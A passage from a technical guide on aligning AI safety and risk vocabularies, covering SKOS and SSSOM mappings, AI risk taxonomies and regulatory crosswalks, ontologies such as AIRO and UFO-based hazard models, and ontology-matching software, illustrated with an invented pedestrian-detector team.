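Small differences between definitions add up. In an invented example, a detector team defines a "child-sized pedestrian" as anyone under 1.2 metres tall, while its supplier sets the limit at 1.3 metres, a regulator at 1.4 and an insurer at 1.5. Each definition is close enough to the next for someone searching for test results, but the first and last differ by 30 centimetres, roughly the height difference between a seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old.

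A chain of exact matches is reliable only if every link is right. SKOS requires "a high degree of confidence" for each link. If the team is 95% sure of each link and the errors are independent, the chance that a chain of five links is entirely right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A single mistake can also spread widely, because exact matches work in both directions. If one wrong link joins a group of four matching terms to another group of five, software will treat all 4 × 5 = 20 pairs across the two groups as exact matches.

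Some inferences that seem safe aren't part of the SKOS standard. For example, if A is an exact match for B, and B has the broader match C, it doesn't follow under SKOS that A has the broader match C. A program that infers this is using an added rule.

NIST runs a public catalogue of mappings with a tool that infers relations between two documents from their links to a third. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes these inferred relations as non-authoritative. Even if both links are "equal", an organisation that complies with one item hasn't necessarily complied with the other. The inferred relations are useful for finding pairs of items, which somebody then has to examine.

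Declaring equivalence too freely can also distort the detector team's statistics. In the earlier test report, the detector missed 400 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians. Suppose it drew boxes near 100 of those 400, but too far to one side for the script to count them. All 400 are false negatives, but the safety engineers might count only the other 300 as missed detections, because the vehicle may well brake for a person whose position is slightly wrong. If the team declares the two concepts equivalent in OWL, the software will report 400 missed detections. If the team makes 'missed detection' a subclass of 'false negative', the software can leave the 100 misplaced boxes out of the safety figures.

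Mapping Commons estimates that a careful check takes 10 to 30 minutes for a correspondence on which important decisions depend, and that a quick confirmation takes 10 to 100 seconds. Checking forty correspondences carefully would take about 7 to 20 hours. That seems reasonable for a vehicle that has to stop for people, and the team could save time by checking less important terms quickly.

### One correspondence in full

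The two glossaries' entries for "robustness" are a good test because they define the same word differently. The machine-learning engineers mean that the model copes with altered or unfamiliar images, while the safety engineers mean that the system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment. To compare these senses, the team could list 100 ways the vehicle might fail to stop for somebody, and each half of the team could mark the failures it would count as a lack of robustness. The figures here are invented.

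| | Counts for the safety engineers | Doesn't count for them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts for the machine-learning engineers | 30, such as fog and glare | 30, such as pixels changed by an attacker | 60 |
| Doesn't count for them | 10, such as black frames from a broken camera | 30, such as worn brakes | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two senses share 30 scenarios, and each also covers some that the other doesn't, so neither is a subset of the other. They intersect. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared scenarios by the number that at least one side counts:

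30 / (60 + 40 − 30) = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

This figure is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that the machine-learning sense covers 30 of the safety engineers' 40 scenarios, or 75%, while the safety sense covers only half of the machine-learning engineers' 60. The result also depends on how finely the team divides its list. If the team splits the attacks into 30 more varieties, all of which count only for the machine-learning engineers, the overlap falls to 30/100, even though the definitions haven't changed. The team should therefore keep the list with the result and shouldn't compare scores from different lists.

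A convenient way to record the correspondence is SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. Mapping Commons explains that SKOS relations can distinguish exact, close, broad and narrow matches, but have no place for confidence or for where a match came from. SSSOM adds both. Its most common form is a plain table with one row per correspondence. Turned on its side, the row for robustness might look like this:

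| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| subject_id | ml:robustness |
| predicate_id | team:intersectsWith |
| object_id | safety:robustness |
| mapping_justification | semapv:ManualMappingCuration |
| author_id | team:engineer-7 |
| confidence | 0.9 |
| similarity_score | 0.43 |
| similarity_measure | Jaccard index |
| comment | Compared over 100 failure scenarios, list version 1. The subject applies to the detector, the object to the braking system. |

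The subject, relation and object are compulsory, and Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model* also requires a justification. The justification slot only names the method used to make the match. "ManualMappingCuration" means that a person made it, and other permitted values cover matches by spelling or by logical reasoning. The reasons for the match have to go in the comment. The team's comment also records that the two senses of "robust" have different bearers, a detector and a braking system. The count of scenarios doesn't show this difference, which would remain even if both halves had marked the same 100 scenarios.

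SSSOM accepts any relation, but its list of common ones includes none for partial overlap. The team therefore has to define "intersectsWith" itself, and can borrow NIST's definition. The listed alternatives are worse because a close match would suggest that the two senses are interchangeable in some searches, and a related match would hide that the overlap is measurable. Mapping Commons advises discussing new relations with its community first, in case others need the same one.

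The record's confidence of 0.9 is the probability that the correspondence is correct, in this case that the two senses intersect. The 0.43 is the size of the overlap. Mapping Commons' *similarity_score* runs from 0, for concepts with nothing in common, to 1, for equivalence. If the team entered 0.43 as its confidence, a reader would conclude that the team thought the correspondence was probably wrong. Mapping Commons' *confidence model* records a reviewer's opinion separately, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, so a second engineer can object without overwriting the first engineer's figure.

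NIST's catalogue also lets mappers give each relation a strength score. But Keller and colleagues call the score subjective and prescribe no method for working it out, so it is hard to interpret unless the mapper explains it. The slot that names the measure partly solves this problem.

SSSOM has a special value, NoTermFound, for terms with no counterpart. The team could use it for 'worn brakes', which no machine-learning glossary is likely to contain. If the row were left empty, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had looked for a counterpart.

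### Linking AI risk taxonomies

Companies and researchers have published so many lists of AI risks that linking them has become a research topic. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's list of the same name and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that connects it to lists from NIST, MIT and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Nexus stores each list separately in a common format and keeps the links between them in SSSOM files. A company that has sorted its systems by NIST's risks can keep using NIST's list and follow the links when it needs IBM's. Users can also add their own lists and links.

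The Atlas's entry for "hallucination" shows how much the type of link matters. It lists both "confabulation" from NIST and "overreliance" from OWASP under the heading "Related Risks", so the two links appear to be of the same kind.

Hallucination and confabulation are nearly the same concept. Bagehorn and colleagues at IBM define hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". NIST uses "confabulation" for false content that a model states confidently. If a model's training data contains a false date for a battle and the model repeats it confidently, that is a confabulation. On a literal reading of IBM's definition it isn't a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. A wrong answer that a model gives hesitantly could be a hallucination without being a confabulation. Strictly, then, the two concepts intersect.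 For someone searching for tests of false output, they are interchangeable, so closeMatch is a reasonable choice.

Overreliance is different because it is something people do. It can occur without hallucination, when a user relies too much on a model that happens to be right, and a model can still hallucinate when the user checks every answer. One can contribute to harm from the other, but because they are different kinds of thing, they are at most a related match. Recording both of the Atlas's links as exact would let software infer that confabulation and overreliance are the same concept. A company that trained its staff to check answers could then appear to have made its model more accurate.

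The auditing firm Eticas takes a stricter approach. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 70 specific risks in 10 categories, with links to 18 laws, standards and other lists. The firm publishes the established part of the taxonomy in SKOS and gives each link one of the five match types. The taxonomy separates reliability, the category linked to NIST's confabulation, from a planned category for overreliance and other problems in how people relate to AI. This separation supports treating the Atlas's two links differently.

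The entry for discrimination against protected groups has nine close matches, one broad match and no exact matches. One close match is to a control requiring an impact assessment, from ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoided an exact match because a harm and an activity aren't the same kind of thing. They are right, but their reason also counts against a close match. Nobody can use 'discrimination' and 'conduct an impact assessment' interchangeably, so relatedMatch would fit better.

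The taxonomy doesn't follow this rule consistently either. Its entry for leaks of personal data is an exact match for one of IBM's risks, revealing personal information in output. The entry is also an exact match for "Prevent PII (personally identifiable information) leakage", a control in AIUC-1, which is a standard for AI agents. Because exact matches chain, software may treat IBM's risk and the control as the same concept, and a program that merges exact matches would create a single entry for the leak and its prevention. A search for systems with that entry would then return both systems that leak personal data and systems with protection against leaks. Risk Atlas Nexus now includes the Eticas taxonomy, so people can come across such links without ever having seen the reasoning behind them.

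Version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy has since renamed the entry on personal data and broadened it to include confidential business information. The old identifier redirects to the new one, so an existing exact match to the old concept now leads to a broader one. SSSOM has slots for the version of each source, and filling them in would make the change visible.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues record gaps better. Of the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI, seven had direct counterparts in their taxonomy and four had partial ones. They reported the remaining area, intellectual property, as a gap instead of broadening one of their own risks to cover it.

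### What crosswalks hide

Many organisations use mappings to avoid doing the same compliance work twice. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that mappings between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act make the three look interchangeable, when they differ in ways that rewording cannot resolve.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
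| Legal status | Voluntary, with certification | Voluntary guidance | Binding law |
| Subject | An organisation's management system | The management of risk over a system's life | AI systems, and the companies that supply or use them |
| Conception of risk | Something an organisation assesses and keeps reducing | Something people measure in context | Mainly a category fixed in advance by a system's intended purpose |

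In Dhiman's example, a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank's measurements might show a low remaining risk, but that doesn't change its legal duties. Similarly, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the bank manages its AI work in an orderly way, not that this system complies with the Act. Dhiman calls treating one as evidence of the other a "category error with liability consequences". Galdon Clavell and colleagues invite this error when they write that one mapped risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". They do separate their 18 sources into three tiers by authority, but the top tier contains voluntary standards as well as law.

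A plain crosswalk records only that two items are related, so readers who take it to mean that one can replace the other are partly at fault. But people who buy or build a crosswalk to save work will naturally read it that way, so the objection is sound as a warning about how they use it.

As a remedy, Dhiman proposes comparing the documents in five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, what controls they require, and what evidence they produce. Organisations would keep one set of controls in eight areas, such as data governance and human oversight, and link each control to its sources and its evidence. They would also record three judgements of risk separately. For the bank, these would be the Act's "high-risk" label, the risk measured in context, and the organisation's own assessment. Organisations would not average the three or let a low measured risk override the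 Act's label.

Keeping the verdicts separate is the best part of the proposal, and it takes almost no extra work. The layers are less reliable than they look, because one of Dhiman's tables gives the subject of the NIST framework as the risk-management function, while another gives it as the AI system and its context of use. Both readings are defensible, but a team would link different items depending on which it followed. The eight areas also bring back some of the original problem. The row for robustness and security is what Scarfone and colleagues call a crosswalk, since it sets Article 15 of the Act beside three NIST characteristics and a group of ISO/IEC controls without stating how any of them are related.

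Dhiman describes the taxonomy as conceptual and leaves field tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it saves effort or catches bad mappings. A team can use the useful part without adopting the whole structure, because SSSOM allows extra slots. Each record could state whether the source is binding, what it governs and how it defines "risk". Someone looking up the link between the bank's certificate and the Act would then see that the certificate concerns the organisation and the Act concerns the credit-scoring system.

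## Building one shared ontology

The detector team's script has to trace logged errors to hazards, so it needs a single model that covers both glossaries. Building one takes six steps: write competency questions, look for models to reuse, choose the classes and relations, add constraints, record the source of each definition, and publish. People usually go through these steps several times.

### AIRO and VAIR

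Golpayegani and colleagues began AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, in 2021. It describes AI systems and their risks in a form that software can search, mainly for companies that must document high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Its four sets of competency questions cover recognising high-risk systems, describing a system's purpose, documenting the system and its risks, and registering it in an EU database.

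The developers used the Act's definitions where they existed and otherwise took definitions from standards. Five came from Article 3 of the Act, including 'AI provider' and 'AI deployer', and eight from ISO 31073, including 'hazard', 'threat' and 'vulnerability'. They also reused 10 classes from other ontologies, such as 'dataset' from a vocabulary for data catalogues.

AIRO has 56 classes and 61 relations between them. Half of the model describes how people use a system, including its purpose, its capabilities and the people it affects. The other half describes risk, and a relation called "hasRisk" joins the two. The first version contained long lists of particular purposes and risk sources. The developers worked through seven versions of the Act as it passed through the EU's institutions, and found that the lists kept changing while the main concepts hardly did. They therefore moved the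 lists into a separate vocabulary, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which has 402 classes, including 118 purposes, 44 sources of risk and 20 kinds of risk control. The detector team could copy this design by keeping 'detection error' in its core model and putting its list of weather conditions in a separate vocabulary.

AIRO has few constraints, partly because of how OWL treats them. An ontology can give a relation a *domain*, the class that its subjects belong to. OWL uses the domain to infer a subject's class, not to reject bad data. If the domain of 'hasRisk' were 'AI system', and somebody recorded that a warehouse has a risk, a reasoner would conclude that the warehouse is an AI system. Golpayegani and colleagues left this domain open. They also let some classes overlap, which makes sense for 'provider' and 'deployer', because one company can be both.

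This flexibility makes one of their tests easier to pass. The developers used two reasoners to check AIRO for contradictions during development, but a model with few constraints leaves little room for contradictions. OOPS!, a program that scans ontologies for common mistakes, flagged the missing constraints, and the developers deliberately left most of them out.

For the last two steps, they linked each class to the document that defines it and published both models at permanent web addresses, under a licence that lets anyone change them. A W3C community group has since adopted them into its Data Privacy Vocabulary.

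### Consequence and impact

The Act's definition of risk covers only harm, while ISO 31073's also includes unexpected benefits, so AIRO's developers couldn't use both. They wrote their own, which defines risk as "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm, and so leaves out ISO's opportunities. People describe such a risk by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. AIRO treats likelihood and severity as separate facts about a risk, so it avoids the Act's vague word "combination" and doesn't require anyone to multiply them.

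The split between consequence and impact is the more useful innovation. A *consequence* is the direct outcome of a risk and affects somebody's objectives. An *impact* is the consequence's effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. Golpayegani and colleagues introduced the split in response to Soler and colleagues' argument that ISO/IEC documents present risk from the organisation's perspective and miss the Act's main concern, people's health, safety and rights.

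AIRO's split between consequences and impacts helps with the example of the invented company whose managers ranked pedestrian injuries near the bottom of their list because an insurer would pay. The vehicle's failure to stop is a consequence, and the pedestrian's broken leg is an impact, which stays on record whatever the insurer pays.

The company's own €200,000 bill is harder to place. It results from the injury, so it comes after the impact, whereas AIRO's definitions run from risk to consequence to impact. The definition of consequence has a related problem. ISO 31073 calls it the outcome of an event, and AIRO's developers replaced "event" with "risk" for accuracy. But people are hurt by events such as collisions, not by a state of uncertainty. A team that logs real collisions would probably want to restore "event" to the definition.

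### Three systems as a test

Golpayegani and colleagues tried out AIRO and VAIR on three systems. The first, Proctify, is an invented program that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. The second is Uber's real-time identity check, which compared drivers' faces with their accounts. Drivers who failed twice in a row lost their contract and licences. Those the system failed to recognise included drivers from ethnic minorities.

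The third is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. Its estimates depend on a questionnaire that victims answer when they report the crime, so ambiguous questions could distort the estimates. Officers are allowed to raise a score that looks too low, but in most cases they have trusted the system.

The developers described each system in AIRO's terms and then replaced general classes with more specific ones from VAIR where they could. The exercise shows that the model, with just 56 classes, can represent the main facts about systems in education, employment and policing, including two that harmed people.

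It is weak evidence of anything more. The developers invented Proctify to show what their ontologies could do, and chose the real incidents partly because detailed documents were available. They also did the modelling themselves, so we don't know whether two people working independently would describe VioGén in the same way. Those two people probably wouldn't choose the same names. In the published extract for Proctify, 'education' and 'student' come from VAIR, but the developers made up a name for the risk, which is inaccuracy for people with darker skin. If another company gave the same risk a different name, software wouldn't connect the two.

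Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a few illustrative examples rather than a comprehensive set of real cases. They point to uptake as further evidence. Excluding the first author's own papers, they analysed 63 works citing AIRO and 58 citing VAIR, and found that 22 reused AIRO as an ontology and 8 reused VAIR. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is one project that builds on AIRO. These figures show that other people find the model convenient, but not that it helps companies document risks correctly.

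### What kind of thing is a hazard?

AIRO stays close to the wording of its source documents. The main alternative is to build on a foundational ontology, a general model of basic categories that every specialised class has to fit into. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) first separates things that persist through time, such as a car, from things that happen, such as a crash. The Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO) makes a similar division. It also includes the *situation*, an arrangement of things at some time, and the *disposition*, a property that shows only when certain events occur, as fragility does when a glass breaks.

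Anyone who adds "hazard" to UFO has to choose among these categories, a choice safety engineers can normally avoid. Suppose an automated vehicle tends not to brake for people in the dark. Last month it approached someone in the dark 200 times and failed to brake 3 times. The number of hazards the script should report depends on which category was chosen.

| If a hazard is... | the script counts... | Hazards last month |
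|---|---|---|
| A disposition | The vehicle's tendency not to brake | 1 |
| A situation | Each approach to a person in the dark | 200 |
| An event | Each failure to brake | 3 |

All three answers are reasonable, and a glossary that defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" doesn't make clear which one the team means. If the machine-learning engineers count events and the safety engineers count dispositions, their monthly totals won't match.

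The drawback of a foundational ontology is the training and coordination it needs. Lewis, Filip and Pandit, in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI* (2021), considered BFO for comparing standards, laws and company policies. They concluded that it would suit a single committee checking its own documents, but needed too much training and coordination for a model that regulators, companies and standards bodies could all add to without a central authority.

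As a compromise, the shared ontology keeps BFO's basic division but takes simpler classes from PROV-O, a W3C ontology for recording where things come from. An *entity* is a thing, an *activity* is something that happens, and an *agent* bears some responsibility for either. Activities use and generate entities, so software can follow a chain of work from one document to the next.

Safety engineering also has light models. *A Core Ontology of Safety Risk Concepts* takes its definitions from car and railway standards because earlier models in the research literature were inconsistent or left out some central concepts. Its developers used it to study where human error may compromise safety. Engineers can easily recognise a model like this because they already use its terms.

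A light model is usually better for comparing documents. The extra categories in a foundational ontology are useful when software has to count things or trace causes, and a team can use the two or three it needs without adopting the whole ontology.

### Ontologies of trustworthiness

Lewis and colleagues modelled what organisations do to manage AI. They derived 17 activities from the common structure of ISO's management standards and recorded what each one uses and produces. For example, identifying stakeholders and their requirements produces two lists, which the organisation then uses to decide the scope of its management system. A company can compare such chains of activities with its own procedures to find missing steps. Lewis and colleagues avoided defining characteristics such as robustness and explainability because they considered the definitions for AI unsettled, so a company can't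 use the model to find out whether two documents mean the same thing by "robust".

The successor, TAIR (the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology), works at the level of individual sentences. In *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) look for the section of a law or standard that defines its terms and for every clause with "shall" or "shall not". They split these clauses into requirements that can't be divided further, and link each to the defined concepts it mentions. From the AI Act they extracted 118 requirements for providers and 46 defined concepts. They describe the Act as still a proposal, so these totals may not match the final law.

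TAIR also has a class for terms that appear in requirements and could be linked to a definition in another document. TAIR identifies 23 of these in the Act. "Robustness" would presumably belong here, because Article 15 requires it and the Act doesn't define it. Engineers could then at least see that its meaning has to come from outside the Act.

In *Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2022), Olszewska tries to make trustworthiness measurable. In her Trustworthy Intelligent System Ontology (TISO), a trustworthy system is dependable and transparent, and a dependable system is maintainable, reliable, safe and secure. A system is reliable if its score on some measure reaches a threshold. For example, she assumes a threshold of 90% accuracy for a program that recognises objects in pictures. If engineers inspect the parts of a system separately, the system is only as transparent as its least transparent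 part.

The formal definitions don't quite do what Olszewska wants. She writes them with the symbol ⊑, which gives necessary conditions only:

Trustworthy system ⊑ Intelligent system ⊓ has dependability ⊓ has transparency.

From this, a reasoner can conclude that a trustworthy system is dependable and transparent, but not that a system with both attributes is trustworthy. An assessor needs that second conclusion, which would require an equivalence (≡). Her rule for trustworthiness over time is also odd because it requires that scores never fall, so a program that slips from 99% to 98% fails while one that stays at 90% passes.

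### When a principle equals a requirement

AI-EO, the AI-Ethics Ontology, combines Australia's eight AI ethics principles with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, so that people can search both at once. Pileggi (2026), in *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, declares some of their entries equivalent. Both frameworks have a principle of fairness, and equating them is fairly harmless. AI-EO also equates the two entries for accountability, which is more difficult because accountability is a principle in the Australian framework and a requirement in the EU guidelines.

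If the equivalence means what OWL's sameAs means, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Australian accountability is a principle.
2. EU accountability is a requirement.
3. Australian accountability and EU accountability are the same thing.
4. Therefore one thing is both a principle and a requirement.

Equating principles with requirements therefore assumes that the difference between them doesn't matter. But a principle states what people should care about, while a requirement states something a developer can meet or fail to meet. In Pileggi's own description of the EU guidelines, principles are the foundations of trustworthy AI and requirements are the way to realise them. Once the two entries are merged, software that lists the requirements in the Australian framework could return accountability, although that framework contains only principles.

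A single constraint would prevent this:

DisjointClasses(Principle, Requirement).

Declaring the two classes disjoint means that nothing can belong to both, so a reasoner would report a contradiction at step 4. AI-EO has five central classes, and Pileggi declares every pair of them disjoint except 'principle' and 'requirement'. He keeps constraints to a minimum to avoid misrepresenting the original frameworks. That concern is fair, but equating the two entries also misrepresents the frameworks.

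AI-EO could keep most of the benefit by leaving the entries separate and linking both to a topic called "accountability" with a relation such as "is about". A search for the topic would still find everything. Pileggi calls the ontology a research prototype and says nobody outside the project has validated it, so there is time to change this.

UFO's categories would help prevent similar mergers among trust terms. Hernandez and colleagues mention that Amaral and colleagues combined a reference ontology of trust with one for software requirements to capture what people need to trust a system. The trust ontology builds on UFO, which has a category for each of the concepts the detector team separated earlier. A driver's trust is a mental state, reliance is an action, and the detector's ability to find pedestrians is a disposition of the detector. If the model declares these categories disjoint,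 a reasoner could reject a record that treats a driver's confidence as a property of the detector.

### Safety and security on one foundation

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have built several UFO-based ontologies of safety and security. Their Hazard Ontology treats a hazard as a situation. *Mitigation Ontology For Analysis of Safety-Critical Systems* (Ali and Lundqvist, 2024) lists what the situation must include: something dangerous, such as a vehicle; a disposition that can do harm, such as its kinetic energy; a victim; and a relation that exposes the victim to the danger.

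This definition is more precise than the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, but it describes a different concept. In Guide 51, a hazard can exist when nobody is near it, and exposure turns it into a 'hazardous situation'. The Mälardalen 'hazard' therefore corresponds to Guide 51's 'hazardous situation' rather than to the entry with the same name, which is closer to the harmful disposition.

*A Combined Security Ontology based on the Unified Foundational Ontology* (Adach, Hänninen and Lundqvist, 2022) merges the main concepts of existing security ontologies. It maps all 12 of its concepts to UFO categories, but only 15 of its 37 relations. The relations without a UFO counterpart include "exploits", "mitigates" and "protects".

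The same three researchers, Adach, Hänninen and Lundqvist, then compared the two models' concepts by name, definition and UFO category in *Concepts and relationships in safety and security ontologies*. No safety concept had the same name as a security concept, but the definitions of seven of the 11 safety concepts at least partly matched those of eight of the 12 security concepts. For example, the safety term "initiator factor", meaning the weakness that lets an accident begin, matches the security term "vulnerability".

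The comparison by category is less convincing. It lists 'hazard' and 'consequence' as exactly the same because both are situations, even though a hazard comes before an accident and a consequence comes after it. Sharing a category is weak evidence that two concepts match, since a bicycle and a mountain are both objects. A difference in category is much better evidence that they don't match, so a foundational ontology is most useful for ruling out correspondences.

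The categories can also be wrong. The comparison suggests that a threat corresponds to an "intentional moment", roughly someone's state of mind, but the security ontology's examples of threats include lightning and earthquakes, which have no intentions.

In *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats*, Adach and colleagues merged the two models into one with 17 concepts: six from safety, six from security and five that the two fields share. They applied it to a quarry where automated vehicles work together. Part of the evaluation checked for circular hierarchies, in which a concept ends up as a kind of itself. The model passed, but this was guaranteed because no concept in it is a kind of any other.

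Ali and Lundqvist extended the Hazard Ontology differently, by adding safety goals, requirements and protective mechanisms. In their example, which is close to the detector project, fog forms and scatters the signals that a vehicle's sensors rely on. The vehicle then perceives its surroundings wrongly and may fail to detect an obstacle, which can lead to a collision. The safety goal is to prevent such collisions, and from it they derive a requirement for different types of sensor. They then derive a software requirement to check the sensors against one another and a hardware requirement to mount them apart, so an engineer can follow the links from the fog to the hardware.

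They also classify faults, errors and failures as events, although they define a fault as a defect and an error as an incorrect state. In UFO's terms, a defect waiting for a trigger looks like a disposition, and an incorrect state looks like a situation. Only a failure is clearly an event. Choosing a foundational ontology doesn't guarantee consistent use of its categories, but it makes inconsistencies like this easier to find. Some of their seven competency questions, such as "What is Verification and Validation?", are also too easy, because a definition of the term is enough to answer them.

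### Finding gaps in a safety case

*An Ontology for Safety Assurance Information Management* (Almendra, Silva and Campelo, 2025) presents the Safety Assurance Ontology, which connects the hazards, requirements, designs and arguments that engineers need for a safety case. Of its 25 competency questions, 12 are meant to find gaps, such as hazards that no safety requirement mitigates.

The ontology also has 22 rules, which show how constraints catch mistakes. One rule classifies anything that mitigates something else as a safety requirement, and another prevents anything from being both a hazard and a requirement. Almendra and colleagues tested the rules by recording that one hazard mitigates another. The reasoner inferred from the first rule that the mitigating hazard was also a safety requirement, which the second rule forbids, so it reported a contradiction. Without the second rule, it would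 have accepted the hazard as a requirement.

They tried the ontology on two public projects, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief and a system for coordinating drones. For the pump, they entered 94 items and 203 links, and the software inferred another 105. It also found possible gaps under seven of the 12 gap questions.

One of the rules could hide a gap. If a requirement mitigates a cause of a hazard, the software infers that it also mitigates the hazard. Suppose fog, glare and worn brakes can each cause the vehicle to hit somebody. If a requirement to service the brakes is in place, the software counts the hazard as mitigated. A gap query that looks for unmitigated hazards won't list this one, even though nobody has dealt with fog or glare. The detector team should also ask which *causes* no requirement mitigates, a question that isn't among the 25.

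Almendra and colleagues surveyed seven researchers and practitioners from their own network. Most recognised the main concepts from their projects, but an engineer and a software developer couldn't relate the ontology's terms to their own work, even after training videos. A shared ontology still needs each group's familiar terms as alternative labels.

### A small core model for the pedestrian detector

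The detector team can build a light model that borrows a few of UFO's distinctions. The model follows Guide 51's terminology, so the *hazard* is the vehicle's tendency not to brake for people in the dark, a *hazardous situation* is an approach to somebody in the dark, and a *failure to brake* is an event. Last month's figures are then one hazard, 200 hazardous situations and three failures to brake.

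Two relations link a false negative to the hazards it can lead to. A missed detection "can lead to" a failure to brake, and a failure to brake "reveals" a hazard. The script follows both links from each missed detection in the log. It treats missed detections as a subclass of false negatives, so the safety figures exclude boxes drawn slightly to one side.

The model records robustness in a class called "robustness finding". A class of robust things would show only whether the detector belonged to it, not what the detector is robust to. Each finding has one bearer, one condition, one criterion for success and at least one test result. The senses of "robust" become three kinds of finding.

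| | Local robustness | Robustness to shifted data | System robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | A detector | A detector | A braking system or a vehicle |
| Condition | Small changes to the pixels of an image | Images unlike the training images | Invalid inputs or a stressful environment |
| Criterion | The same output | A drop in performance within an agreed limit | Correct functioning |
| Source of the definition | Machine-learning research | Machine-learning research | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 |

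The published version should give the exact source and edition for each column. The invented tests from earlier then produce records like these, with limits that the team has to choose:

| Bearer | Condition | Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fog | Finds at most 5 percentage points fewer pedestrians | 7 points fewer | No |
| Vehicle | Fog | Fails to stop safely in at most 20 of 100,000 encounters | 10 | Yes |
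| Detector | Changes of up to ε per pixel | Same output for every tested image | Output changed for at least 35% of images | No |

The first two findings have opposite results for the same fog, but they don't contradict each other because they have different bearers, the detector and the vehicle. Although the detector is part of the vehicle, the model by design has no rule that transfers a finding from a part to the whole or from the whole to a part.

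The team adds constraints stating that detectors, braking systems and vehicles are disjoint classes, and that only detectors can have findings of local robustness. If an engineer records such a finding for the braking system, the reasoner infers that the braking system is also a detector and reports a contradiction.

Other mistakes need a different kind of check, because OWL doesn't treat missing information as false. If a finding has no condition, the reasoner infers that one exists but hasn't been recorded. If a finding lists both fog and glare where only one condition is allowed, the reasoner infers that fog and glare are the same thing, unless the team has declared them different. The team can catch blank fields with a query, as Almendra and colleagues do for their gaps, or with SHACL, a W3C language for checking whether data has the required form.

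With these checks, nobody can enter the project report's claim that the pedestrian detector is robust until they have recorded the condition, the criterion and the test result.

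## Finding correspondences with software and checking them

The detector team can find the correspondences between its two glossaries by reading them, but this becomes impractical with larger vocabularies. NIST's glossary of trustworthy AI has 511 defined terms and the vocabulary of ISO 26262 has more than 180 entries, which makes over 90,000 possible pairs. Looking at each pair once, for ten seconds, would take more than 250 hours. *Ontology matching* software reduces these pairs to a list that people can check.

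### How a matcher works

Matching programs usually start with labels. They put the labels into a standard form, for example by converting capitals to lower case and removing underscores and plural endings, and then measure how similar they are. A common measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one label into the other. Next, the programs compare other information recorded about each concept, such as synonyms and definitions. They can also compare structure. If 'detection error' in one glossary corresponds to 'perception error' in the other, the narrower concepts under them are more likely to correspond too.

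The matcher then combines these comparisons into one score. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (Rovai, 2026) uses a program that takes a weighted average of the comparisons for which both vocabularies have data. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for labels, 0.3 for definitions and 0.2 for structure. The similarities below are invented.

| Pair | Labels | Definitions | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
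| 'Robustness' and 'robustness' | 1.0 | 0.4 | No data | (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.8 ≈ 0.78 |
| 'False negative' and 'missed detection' | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.43 |

The matcher selects correspondences by keeping pairs that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would mark the two senses of "robustness" as equivalent, although they only overlap, and would miss the close relation between a false negative and a missed detection. Many matchers also allow each concept only one match. If the safety glossary had separate entries for the robustness of a component and of a vehicle, such a matcher could link the machine-learning entry to only one of them.

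The last step is repair. The matcher looks for correspondences that make the merged vocabularies contradict each other, and deletes or weakens them.

### When labels mislead

How far labels can be trusted depends on the subject. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run contests for matchers since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the task of matching an ontology of mouse anatomy with one of human anatomy, 99.7% of the pairs with identical labels were correct. For ontologies about organising conferences, the figure was 76%. In the tasks on the circular economy (reusing and recycling materials), all four matchers wrongly linked concepts because their names shared a word. One of the matchers, Matcha, was wrong about every pair to which it gave its highest confidence.

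AI safety vocabularies are probably harder still, because each community has defined words like "robustness", "error" and "assurance" for itself. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a UK government standard for exchanging information is linked to HQDM, a data model behind the country's plans for digital copies of its infrastructure. Both have a class called "event", but an event in the government standard lasts for some time and has participants, while an event in HQDM is an instant with no duration. The HQDM concept that matches the government's "event" is "activity". Two established matchers, LogMap and its simpler version LogMapLt, paired "event" with "event".

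### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators score a matcher against a *reference list* of correspondences that experts consider correct. Suppose the list has 40 correspondences and the matcher proposes 50, 30 of which are on the list.

- *Precision* is the share of proposals that are right: 30/50 = 0.60.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference list that the matcher found: 30/40 = 0.75.
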